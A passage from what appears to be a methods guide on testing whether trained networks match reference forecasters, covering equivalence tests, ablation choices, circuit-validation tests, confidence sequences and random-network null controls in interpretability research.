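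| 0.02, 0.05, 0.11 | −0.054 to 0.174 | −0.017 to 0.137 | No | Undecided |

In the experiment with gaps around 0.033 bits, the whole interval lies above 0.02, which is good evidence of a mismatch rather than just a failure to show a match. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, study tolerant tests, which are designed to detect such mismatches. The null hypothesis is that the distance is within the tolerance, so a rejection shows that the model is too far from the reference.

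Kania and colleagues take their motivating example from particle physics, where physicists can't write down the distribution that the standard theory predicts and have to approximate it with simulators. The simulators are known to be slightly wrong, so physicists set a tolerance that reflects the known errors and count a discrepancy as a discovery only if it exceeds that tolerance. A researcher with a sampled reference is in much the same position. However, Kania and colleagues show that a larger tolerance generally makes real discrepancies harder to detect. A tolerant test also takes closeness as its null hypothesis, so failing to reject it is still not evidence of a match.

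### Justifying the tolerance

The result of an equivalence test depends on the tolerance, so the researcher has to choose it in advance. The five-run example passes at any tolerance above 0.0136 bits, which includes 0.02 but not 0.01.

In the bijection task, the researcher can use the reference to justify the choice of tolerance before training anything. The forecaster that always updates one pair late has an average gap of 0.22 bits. A network that makes this mistake on one sequence in ten and is otherwise perfect has a gap of 0.022 bits. A tolerance of 0.02 bits therefore excludes any network that ignores the latest pair on more than about 9% of sequences.

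*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to choose a tolerance without such a calculation. Forty-seven people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions by comparing them with reference answers from experts. Eight models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5% of the maximum, and the differences between them were not significant. Because a lack of significant differences doesn't show that models are alike, Aledhari and colleagues also ran equivalence tests. All 28 pairs passed with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and 24 passed with a tolerance of 3 points.

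Reporting a stricter tolerance is good practice because readers who find 5 points too generous can see what changes. The justification for 5 points is weaker. Aledhari and colleagues argue that it is about a tenth of the gap between the eight models and the two best ones, which they put at 30 to 48 points depending on the subject area. But they also report a gap of only 19 points for questions of professional knowledge, and 5 points is about a quarter of that. They describe the tolerance as fixed in advance, yet the gap that justifies it comes from the same data. Users might also notice a 5-point difference even if it is small compared with another difference in the study.

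The published numbers are also inconsistent. Aledhari and colleagues say they used unpaired tests on the 62 question averages, but judging by their published confidence intervals, even two models with identical averages would have failed an unpaired equivalence test with a 3-point margin. A paired test would have been more suitable because the eight models tend to do badly on the same questions (the correlations are 0.85 to 0.95). It subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, which removes this shared variation and could plausibly produce the passes they report.

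Guo and colleagues also used a tolerance of 5 points, without giving a reason for it. They tested whether a prompt that encourages longer reasoning improves the accuracy of twelve language models on puzzles that require rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring items. The measured gains were 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the equivalence tests passed. Guo and colleagues wanted to rule out the theory that the models fail merely because they prefer short answers. If that theory were true, they estimate that the prompt would add more than 10 points, which is well outside the tolerance. But they also estimate that further training on worked solutions would then add as little as 5 points, and they concede that passing the test is logically compatible with an effect of that size. For GPT-4o the gain was 0.8 points with a p-value of 0.38, which for three pairs of runs implies a 90% interval of about −1.3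 to 2.9.

This interval is well inside the tolerance, but Guo and colleagues warn that their three runs aren't independent samples. They had turned off the models' random sampling, so the runs differ only because of small irregularities in the servers' calculations. The interval therefore measures how closely repeated runs agree, not how much the result would change with other puzzles or prompts. A better test would compare the two prompts on each puzzle and count how often only one of them leads to a correct answer. They couldn't do this because they had saved the results without linking them across prompts, and they call the evidence for equivalence "suggestive".

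### Intervals for a whole curve

An average over positions can hide a mismatch in part of the curve. In the bijection task, a network that updates one pair late at positions 2 to 5 and matches the reference exactly afterwards has gaps of 0.07 to 0.09 bits at those positions. Its average gap over all 20 positions is only 0.016 bits, within the tolerance of 0.02. To claim that the model follows the whole reference curve, a researcher has to test each position.

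The usual plot shows a 95% interval at every position, and readers look for places where the reference falls outside it. Even if the model's true curve equals the reference everywhere, each interval has a 5% chance of excluding the reference. If the intervals at the 19 positions after the first pair were independent, at least one would exclude it with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 0.62, so a single exclusion is no evidence of a deviation. The positions are usually correlated, which lowers this probability, but it stays above 5% unless they are perfectly correlated.

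The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of positions. Each interval then has a 0.26% chance of missing, and the chance that any of the 19 misses is at most the sum of these chances, 5%, whatever the correlations. With many test sequences, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.01, which makes the intervals 53% wider. With only five training runs, it rises from 2.8 to 6.7, which can make the intervals too wide to be useful.

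A simultaneous band, which covers the whole true curve in 95% of experiments, can be narrower because it takes the correlations into account. The researcher resamples whole sequences as before. For each resample, they take the difference between the resampled curve and the original at every position, divide it by the standard error there, and record the largest absolute value. The 95th percentile of these largest values is then the multiplier for the standard error at every position. It is close to 1.96 if the positions are almost perfectly correlated and close to 3 if they are independent. If the reference leaves the band anywhere, the model deviates from the reference. The band relies on the bootstrap, so it works with many test sequences but not with a handful of training runs.

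Claiming a match at every position needs no correction for multiple testing. Fogarty and Small run two one-sided tests at each point of the curve, all at the 5% level, and claim equivalence only if every test passes. If the claim is false, the true gap lies outside the tolerance in at least one position. The tests at that position have at most a 5% chance of both passing, and requiring all the other tests to pass too can only lower the chance of a false claim.

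Fogarty and Small also suggest that if the tests were independent, each could use a higher level, which for 20 points would be 0.05^(1/20), or 0.86 (they print 0.87). The higher level is safe only if a model outside the tolerance at one point is outside it at all of them. A model that is well within the tolerance at 19 points and exactly on its edge at the remaining one would pass about 86% of the time. The researcher should therefore keep the 5% level.

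When a model must pass every test, models that match the reference often fail. If a matching model has a 95% chance of passing at each of 19 independent positions, it passes all of them only 38% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing them all, it needs a 98.8% chance at each position, which requires more test sequences or more training runs.

The tolerance can also vary along the curve. Fogarty and Small use a band that is half as wide in the middle of a breath as at its ends, because doctors rely most on the moments around maximum volume. They chose this band to illustrate the method and say that lung specialists should set the real one. The average curves of the two devices passed at all 25 points, but the test could not show that the devices were equally variable from breath to breath.

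A correction is needed again if the researcher runs all the tests and then claims a match only where they passed. Each position outside the tolerance then has its own 5% chance of passing wrongly, so the chance of at least one false match grows with the number of such positions. In the study by Aledhari and colleagues, the claim that all eight language models are equivalent within 5 points requires all 28 pairwise tests to pass, so each can be run at the 5% level without a correction. Naming the 24 pairs that passed at 3 points makes 24 separate claims, which need a correction.

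Corrections for tests of difference work the other way. They make significance harder to reach, so a real effect is easier to miss. Guo and colleagues applied a refined version of the Bonferroni correction across their many comparisons and note that the effect of the longer-reasoning prompt remained non-significant. Their evidence that the prompt makes little difference comes from the equivalence tests.

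## Ablation experiments: which parts of the model produce the match

A small gap shows that a network's forecasts are close to the reference, but not which parts of the network are responsible. An ablation tests this by removing a component and measuring how much the gap grows. If a researcher measures the gap on the same sequences before and after the ablation, the reference's loss cancels when one gap is subtracted from the other. The difference is the log loss added by the ablation, so errors in the reference don't affect it.

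The entropy error lacks this advantage, and it can also miss an ablation that moves probability from the right outputs to wrong ones.

### What takes the component's place

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which all later layers read. A researcher who removes a component therefore has to decide what the later layers receive instead. There are four common choices:

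- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the output that the component produces on a different input.
- Optimal ablation uses whichever constant gives the ablated network the lowest average loss.

These can give very different answers. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads 64 times in 65, and the tosses so far have made clear which it is. One component outputs 2 for the fair coin and 8 for the loaded one. Later layers subtract 2 and treat the result as the base-2 logarithm of the odds on heads, so an output of 2 gives even odds and 8 gives odds of 64 to 1. The intact network matches the reference exactly.

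| Component's output | Value passed on | Forecast of heads | Gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 or 8, matching the coin | 50% or 98.5% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 20% | 1.25 |
| Resampled | 2 or 8, at random | 50% or 98.5% | 0.73 |
| Mean | 5 | 88.9% | 0.39 |
| Optimal | 3.53 | 74.2% | 0.27 |

All four replacements remove the information about which coin is in use. A forecaster without that information can do no better than 74.2%, so losing it accounts for 0.27 bits of the damage. Any damage beyond that comes from the replacement value. The later layers turn a zero into odds of 4 to 1 against heads, a forecast the intact network never makes. Both resampled values occur in the intact network, but half the time the value drawn belongs to the wrong coin, which makes some forecasts confidently wrong.

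The order can differ in other networks, but optimal ablation never gives a larger gap than zero or mean ablation, since it uses the constant that gives the lowest loss. Its gap also can't exceed that of random resampling, because the resampled loss is an average of the losses from different constants.

Researchers can also choose the other input so that it differs in only one respect. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gives the example of a prompt about a war that began in 1973, which the model should complete with a later year. The researcher runs the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, then replaces the component's original output with its output from that run. The replacement still carries information about the grammar and topic, but not that the end year must be at least 1973.

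### Removing a component before or after training

Ablating a component of a trained network shows whether that network relies on it, while training a new network without the component shows whether such a network can learn the task. The results can differ because a network trained without the component can learn to use other parts to perform the same function.

The LSTM that Agarwal and colleagues trained on the bijection task, for example, has no attention but comes nearly as close to the reference entropy as the transformer in the same comparison (0.009 bits against 0.007). A transformer that has learned to use attention would presumably still fail if all of its attention were removed after training.

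### Layers and heads in the wind tunnels

Agarwal and colleagues removed the six layers of their bijection transformer one at a time. Each removal raised the entropy error more than tenfold, averaged over three seeds, and they conclude that no layer is redundant. They say this also holds for the hidden-Markov task, but the figure they cite covers only bijections.

A network could lose a layer, have ten times the error, and still be much closer to the reference than a forecaster that always updates one pair late. The intact network's error is 0.003 bits, so a tenfold increase brings it to only 0.03 bits, while the late forecaster's entropy error is 0.22 bits.

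The paper doesn't state what replaced the removed outputs. "Removing" a layer suggests zero ablation, in which the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, but mean ablation could have given much smaller errors. Each removal also takes out a layer's attention and feed-forward parts together, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

The damage also doesn't show that the task needs six steps. Training adapts each layer to the output of the layers before it, so removing any layer from such a precise network is likely to hurt performance. Training a five-layer network from scratch would better test whether the depth is necessary.

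Agarwal and colleagues report that removing one particular head in the first layer severely disrupts the forecasts, while many heads in later layers are partly redundant. They present these results as averages over three seeds but don't explain how they matched heads between networks. Head numbers are arbitrary, so the head that does a given job could be number 2 in one network and number 5 in another.

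They call this the "hypothesis-frame head" and propose that it lays out the possible hypotheses for later layers to eliminate. The ablation shows only that later layers depend on the head. The evidence for its role comes from the first layer's key vectors, which attention uses to match positions with one another. These vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.052. The paper compares this with 0.082 for what it describes as random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent random vectors in 192 dimensions average about 0.058, so the trained keys' average is only 10% lower than chance. The keys of an untrained network would average about 0.082, so they may have been the baseline.

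### A variant without late attention

For the hidden-Markov task, Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of the transformer without attention in its top two layers. A later passage implies that they switched off attention in the original network after training, but the method section clearly describes training a separate one. They trained both networks on sequences of 20 steps.

| Test length | Full model, entropy error (bits) | Variant (bits) | Ratio | Difference (bits) |
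|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.00157 | 21 | 0.0015 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 | 44 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 | 62 | 1.76 |

At length 20, the training length, the variant's error is 21 times the full model's but still less than 0.002 bits, which would meet almost any sensible tolerance. The ratio alone could make late attention seem crucial to the match at this length, even though the difference is negligible. At lengths 30 and 50, both the ratio and the difference show that the variant fails.

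At length 50, the variant's error is more than four times that of the multilayer perceptron (0.40 bits), which never learned the task and can barely update at all. The variant has therefore lost more than the ability to update its beliefs. One possible cause is that these transformers learn a separate vector for each position, and training on 20 steps never adjusts the vectors for later positions. These untrained vectors may impair the variant's forecasts even though the full model tolerates them.

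Agarwal and colleagues conclude that late attention is essential for stable inference on long sequences. Their results support the narrower claim that the variant they trained doesn't extend to longer sequences. To show that *late* attention matters, they would also need to test variants without attention in two of the earlier layers. If those failed just as badly, the position of the missing attention wouldn't matter. They also don't report how much the variant's results differ between seeds, although length generalisation can easily vary from one training run to the next.

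### False positives and false negatives

Ablating a component can worsen a model's predictions even if the component plays no role in the inference. Suppose a component outputs 2 on every input and later layers subtract 2. The component carries no information, but setting it to zero changes the forecast for a fair coin from 50% to 20% and increases the expected loss by 0.32 bits. The later layers never received this value in training, so their response to it is little evidence of how they normally work. Mean ablation would correctly show no effect here. In a real network, though, the mean output can also be a combination of values that no input produces.

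The opposite error occurs when a network can produce the same result in more than one way. If two heads both output the number for the coin and later layers use the larger one, zeroing either head alone changes nothing, but zeroing both raises the loss by 1.25 bits. A researcher who tests one head at a time would conclude that neither matters.

Real networks contain such redundancy. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) reviews several cases, including the "Hydra effect", in which backup heads contribute more after researchers ablate an important head. It also cites work on Llama 2 7B, where several parallel pathways write the same answer into the residual stream, each drawing on a different part of the prompt. Removing components in pairs or larger groups can expose this redundancy, but the number of groups quickly becomes unmanageable. A transformer with 36 heads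 has 630 pairs and more than 7,000 groups of three.

To help identify false positives, researchers also remove random components similar to the claimed one. For an attention head, these are randomly chosen heads from the same layer with outputs of similar size. If removing the claimed head adds 0.3 bits to the log loss and removing the random heads typically adds 0.25 bits, most of the effect reflects general damage. Researchers should choose the claimed head before seeing the results, since one of 36 heads will always have the largest effect.

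### Testing a claimed circuit

Many interpretability papers attribute a behaviour to a whole circuit rather than a single component, then test this by ablating everything outside the circuit and checking whether the behaviour remains. Shi and colleagues turned such checks into significance tests and applied them to six published circuits. The models were small even for 2024, but the tests illustrate problems that are still relevant.

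Two of the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer, so the true circuit is known. The other four are circuits that researchers found in trained models:

- Induction continues a repeated pattern, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".
- Indirect object identification (IOI) completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
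- Greater-than picks an end year later than the start year.
- Docstring predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model. Its null hypothesis is that this happens on 40% to 60% of inputs, and the circuit passes if the test doesn't reject this hypothesis. This reverses the equivalence tests of the previous section, where the null hypothesis was a mismatch. If a circuit outscored the model on only two prompts out of ten, the p-value would be 0.18, and the circuit would pass. Using fewer prompts therefore makes passing easier. The test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit passes if it is far better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the other half, but fails if it is always slightly worse.

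The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still related to the full model's. If the circuit alone produces the behaviour, the two sets of scores should be unrelated. Here too, the null hypothesis is the desired result, so a circuit is more likely to pass when the dataset is small or noisy.

In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues remove one edge (a connection between two components) from the circuit and measure how much the score changes. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of that path's edges, which are presumably not useful. The circuit fails if it has any edge whose removal changes the score no more than removing one of these random edges does.

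| Circuit | Equivalence (how often it outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.00) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.67) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues report a pass in the main text, but in the appendix they report that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differ significantly from random ones. The failures on the equivalence test are convincing because failing requires enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis. The induction circuit's pass on independence is much weaker evidence. Its dataset has only 40 text sequences, and the measured dependence is 0.001, the same to three decimals as for the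 IOI and docstring circuits, which failed the test. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real discrepancy.

They also tested whether each claimed circuit is closer to the full model than at least 90% of random circuits. The null hypothesis is that it is not, so rejecting it supports the claim. With a sample of 100 random circuits, rejection at the 5% level requires the claimed circuit to beat at least 96. The IOI and greater-than circuits passed even against random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits with 30% as many. All four circuits are therefore much better than chance, though none reproduces the full model's performance. The greater-than circuit works equally well without about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit without about a fifth.

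Removing the claimed IOI or greater-than circuit did more damage than replacing everything in the model when the replacement values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. This is plausibly because replacing everything reproduces the model's coherent response to the altered prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes values from two prompts in a way that the model never encounters. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

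### Intervals that allow repeated checking

Ablation studies take a lot of compute, so researchers often check the results as they come in and stop once they are clear. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this early stopping. If a researcher tests at the 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive is about 14%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes confidence sequences, which are series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. This probability holds however often the researcher checks the results. The simplest version works for any score between 0 and 1. For a sample size n fixed in advance, a standard 95% interval extends √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) on either side of the average. The sequence replaces the 0.05 with 0.05 × 6/(π²n²),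 which shrinks with n so that the error probabilities for all sample sizes sum to 5%. With 2,000 prompts, the margin is 0.070 instead of 0.030, but the researcher can stop at any time.

The margin is smaller when the scores vary little. Asiaee also uses a version based on betting, in which an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money for each candidate value of the true average and bets that the candidate is wrong. If the candidate is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The sequence excludes a candidate once the gambler reaches 20 units. For the IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the margin with 2,000 prompts fell from 0.070 to 0.005.

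Asiaee tested these circuits by running the ablation in reverse. The researcher gives the model an altered prompt, then replaces some heads' outputs with the outputs those heads produced on the original prompt. The score is the share of the original behaviour that returns, limited to between 0 and 1.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to show at least 90% | Prompts needed to show at least 95% |
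|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The high recovery is well established, but it is weak evidence that any of these circuits is complete. Three heads, the "name movers", recover 96%, and ten more add less than one percentage point. The name movers contribute directly to the output, so restoring them can bring back the answer regardless of what happened earlier in the network. Recovery therefore can't show how the model selects which name to move.

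The result also applies only to the kind of intervention tested. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and swapped some units' values with those from another image, in both the original and the compressed network. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks gave the same answer 99.0% of the time under the best compression method. With a 50% chance, they agreed only 68.9% of the time. A claim of fidelity therefore has to specify the intervention. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but does not show that this quantity captures the mechanism.

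The same approach would work for comparing a model with a prescribed reference if the researcher measured total variation distance, which always lies between 0 and 1. Log loss has no upper limit, so the simple version of the approach doesn't apply to it.

### How much the circuit itself varies

These intervals apply to a fixed circuit, but researchers find circuits from a limited set of prompts, and another set might have led to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Their method scores every edge by the effect of replacing it, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the most important edges.

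An edge's exact effect varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the fast approximations that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeds the mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. But the final step keeps or drops each edge by comparing its score with a cut-off, so small fluctuations can still add or remove any edge whose score is near the cut-off.

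To see how much the circuits change, Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The index was 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts.

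New datasets better reflect a real repetition of the study, so the bootstrap may overstate the instability. A bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and contains only about 63% of the distinct ones, so the search has less information to use. Méloux and colleagues instead take the higher figures as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts.

They tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 under the bootstrap as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold is hard for small circuits to meet. Two six-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 5/7, or 0.71, and several of the IOI circuits in their Llama experiments have between three and nine edges. They also point out that the index treats all edges alike, so a circuit can look unstable when its core edges stay the same and only peripheral ones change.

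The choice of method mattered even more than the prompts. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven variants of the search produced circuits that were each compared with the most typical one. Two of them had an overlap below 0.1 with the typical circuit, yet they disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, compared with 19% for the typical circuit. For the IOI task, the overlap was as low as 0.07, but those circuits all disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Differences between circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour reveal little about the mechanism. The greater-than result is more interesting because nearly disjoint circuits performed about equally well.

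### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues examined whether circuits that look different also work differently. In their main task, the input contains a random series of words and later repeats the beginning of the series, and the model has to copy the word that came next the first time. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and added a control condition with natural word frequencies. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) produced 75 circuits.

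The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. But searches within the same band also produced different circuits, so part of the variation comes from the search. Edges found in only one band also improved performance in the others. In all models except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Exchanging internal activity between bands also suggested that the models process rare and common words similarly, despite the differences in edges.

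Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the different circuits implement the same computation, but elsewhere they say only that they found no reliable evidence of different computations. The second claim is safer because a non-significant difference is not evidence of a match, though they do more than most to address this problem. They calculate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, for a circuit in its own band. They also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these used different components for each rule, and their method detected the difference in all six. These results make a large difference between bands unlikely, but they didn't test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

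How a researcher runs a circuit can also hide such differences. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, while stricter ones keep only the selected edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the looser method raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look small and accurate when most of its accuracy comes from edges outside it.

Apparent similarity can be just as misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The circuits from an ordinary network and one in which 75% of the weights were zero shared few groups of connections, sometimes little more than expected by chance, but their ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped strongly.

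Much of that overlap arose because many heads had equal scores and a fixed rule decided which of them made the top ten. If all 1,024 heads in each network had equal scores, a rule that picks the lowest-numbered heads would select the same ten in both networks, whereas random choices would share only 0.1 heads on average. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

They also used ablation to check a difference between circuits. Some proofs need one rule and others combine several, and the circuits for combined proofs included components absent from the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these extra components from a sparse network lowered accuracy on combined proofs but largely preserved it on single-rule proofs. This is better evidence of a separate function than any overlap score. The remaining alternative explanation is general damage to the network, since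 combined proofs have longer answers that must be exactly right and may fail first. Removing the same number of random components would show how much of the drop comes from such damage.

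## Control comparisons: random networks, simple predictors and rival references

Removing random components shows how much of an ablation's effect is general damage. The match also needs controls, because a model can seem to match a reference when the analysis method creates the resemblance, the task is easy, or a different reference makes nearly the same predictions.

| Control | What the researcher does | What a clear difference rules out |
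|---|---|---|
| Null system | Runs the same analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism | The analysis gives this result for any network |
| Simple predictor | Measures how close a predictor with little or no inference comes to the reference | The match needs no inference |
| Rival reference | Measures the model's distance from another ideal on the same data | The other ideal fits equally well |

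### Analysing a random network

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier's decision. Some maps still looked plausible. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks for probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. In a control task, every word has an arbitrary label. A probe that predicts these labels almost as well as the real ones can memorise a label for each word, so its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

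*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this idea into a general test. Besides the probe described earlier, its example of a BERT network with random parameters includes a check of whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with a sentence's sentiment. Some correlations are significant at the 5% level. The check deliberately omits a correction for multiple comparisons, which, according to the paper, would probably remove the whole effect.

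A probe can find real information about sentiment in a BERT with random weights, even though that information did not come from BERT's training. The random network still gives each word its own vector, so a sentence's average activation depends on the words in it, and the probe can learn that some words are common in bad reviews.

### A test against random networks

The proposed test starts with a score for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy. The researcher then creates B random networks with the same architecture, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

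p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores. With 100 random networks, three of which score at least as high, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. A researcher who tests twelve layers with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 239 random networks.

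The paper claims that randomising all the weights rules out all dead-salmon results. This is too strong, because about one random network in 20 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

Three probing experiments with 100 random networks each show how much the choice of baseline matters.

| Property (model) | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences (BERT) | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
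| Part of speech in 500 sentences (BERT) | Large effects | Much smaller effects, significant only in the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places (Pythia-160M) | Even the input embeddings are far better | The final layers are significantly better |

In the experiment on places, the random networks kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens before the first layer. A probe on these vectors alone has an R-squared of about 0.45. Random layers lower this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers do slightly better than the random ones. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing might credit its layers with geographic knowledge that was mostly in the embeddings.

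The paper reports a final-layer advantage of about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. That shows the difference is real, but not that it is large. Networks with the same embeddings probably have similar scores, so even a small difference can be many standard deviations.

Training may still have added something despite the sentiment result, and the advantage over random networks grows in the later layers. Similarly, according to the paper, layers that fail the test for parts of speech may still contain that information, because the word vectors provide much of it and random layers preserve it.

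The right null system depends on the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising all but the embeddings tests whether the layers add anything to them. A random network is a weak control for claims about forecasts. In the bijection task, it would give all symbols roughly equal probability, which clearly would not match the reference. A network trained on data without the relevant structure is more informative, which is why Feder and Urbanke trained one on shuffled sequences.

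### Failures that a null system can't detect

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with other data, seeds or settings.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
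- Estimand/claim mismatch: the researcher measured something other than what the claim is about.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and null systems can deal with much of the mismatch between measurement and claim. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deeper problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With either unit set to zero, the output still equals the input, so a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour, and so does a circuit containing only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, because they are the same size.

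Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 does help. The output becomes 1, which the circuit containing only B fails to predict. Only the circuit with both units predicts the result of every such intervention. A comparison with random networks would not have revealed this, since both pathways exist.

The paper also limits its framework, excluding exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of how well people understand an explanation. It also excludes systems that researchers can't describe as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploratory work is reasonable as long as nobody presents the resulting hypotheses as findings.

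### Fitting a causal explanation to a random network

Evidence from interventions also needs a null system for comparison. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examined a method that searches a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm. One test used the IOI task from the previous section, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned.

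The researcher runs the network on two sentences, then reruns it on the first, replacing the part of its internal state that supposedly holds a variable of the reference algorithm with the same part from the second. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should change as the algorithm predicts. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that are correct.

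To locate the variable, the researcher trains an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the network's internal state in new coordinates. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, some map aligns any algorithm perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- No layer loses information about the input.
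- Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem doesn't cover random networks, because they don't meet its last assumption, but the experiments tested them. With a flexible map, the algorithm's fit on the IOI task reached 100% for all the random Pythia models tested, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models fail this task even after full training, and the algorithm fitted them less well then than before training. The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, but with an eight-layer map the fit was nearly perfect at every stage. On a simpler yes-or-no task, the fit for a random three-layer network was over 80%.

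These results are possible because a random network's internal state still identifies the input. A flexible map can learn to compute the expected output from that state, and the researcher then attributes the map's computation to the network. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. A high score with a linear map is therefore better evidence of an algorithm, but linear maps can miss variables that the network encodes non-linearly.

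Sutter and colleagues point out that their theorem only shows that a perfect map exists, through what amounts to extreme overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it works on new inputs. But they measured accuracy in their experiments on held-out examples, so the learned maps did work on new inputs of the same kind. Anyone who uses a flexible map should also fit an equally complex one to random networks and report both accuracies.

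### How much a simple predictor explains

On some tasks, a predictor that does little inference comes close to the reference. In Feder and Urbanke's task with hidden pairs, a predictor that ignores the pairs did as well as a two-layer transformer. Ozelim and Zenil used a keystroke predictor as a similar comparison.

Dividing the model's gap by the simple predictor's gap gives the fraction of the predictor's distance from the reference that remains. The five bijection networks in the earlier invented example have a mean gap of 0.0114 bits. That is less than 1% of the gap of a forecaster that always gives each symbol 5%, but about 5% of the gap of one that updates one pair late. The late forecaster is the more useful control because it lacks only the ability to use the latest pair, so beating it shows that the network has that ability. Beating the constant forecaster shows only that the network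 uses something in the sequence.

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compares a transformer with a simple predictor, nearest neighbours, which averages the outputs of the three most similar earlier inputs. The transformer learned linear regression with eight coefficients and no noise. For almost any number of examples, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares, divided by the number of coefficients, was below 0.01. Its predictions differed much more from those of nearest neighbours, so the transformer does more than copy outputs from similar examples.

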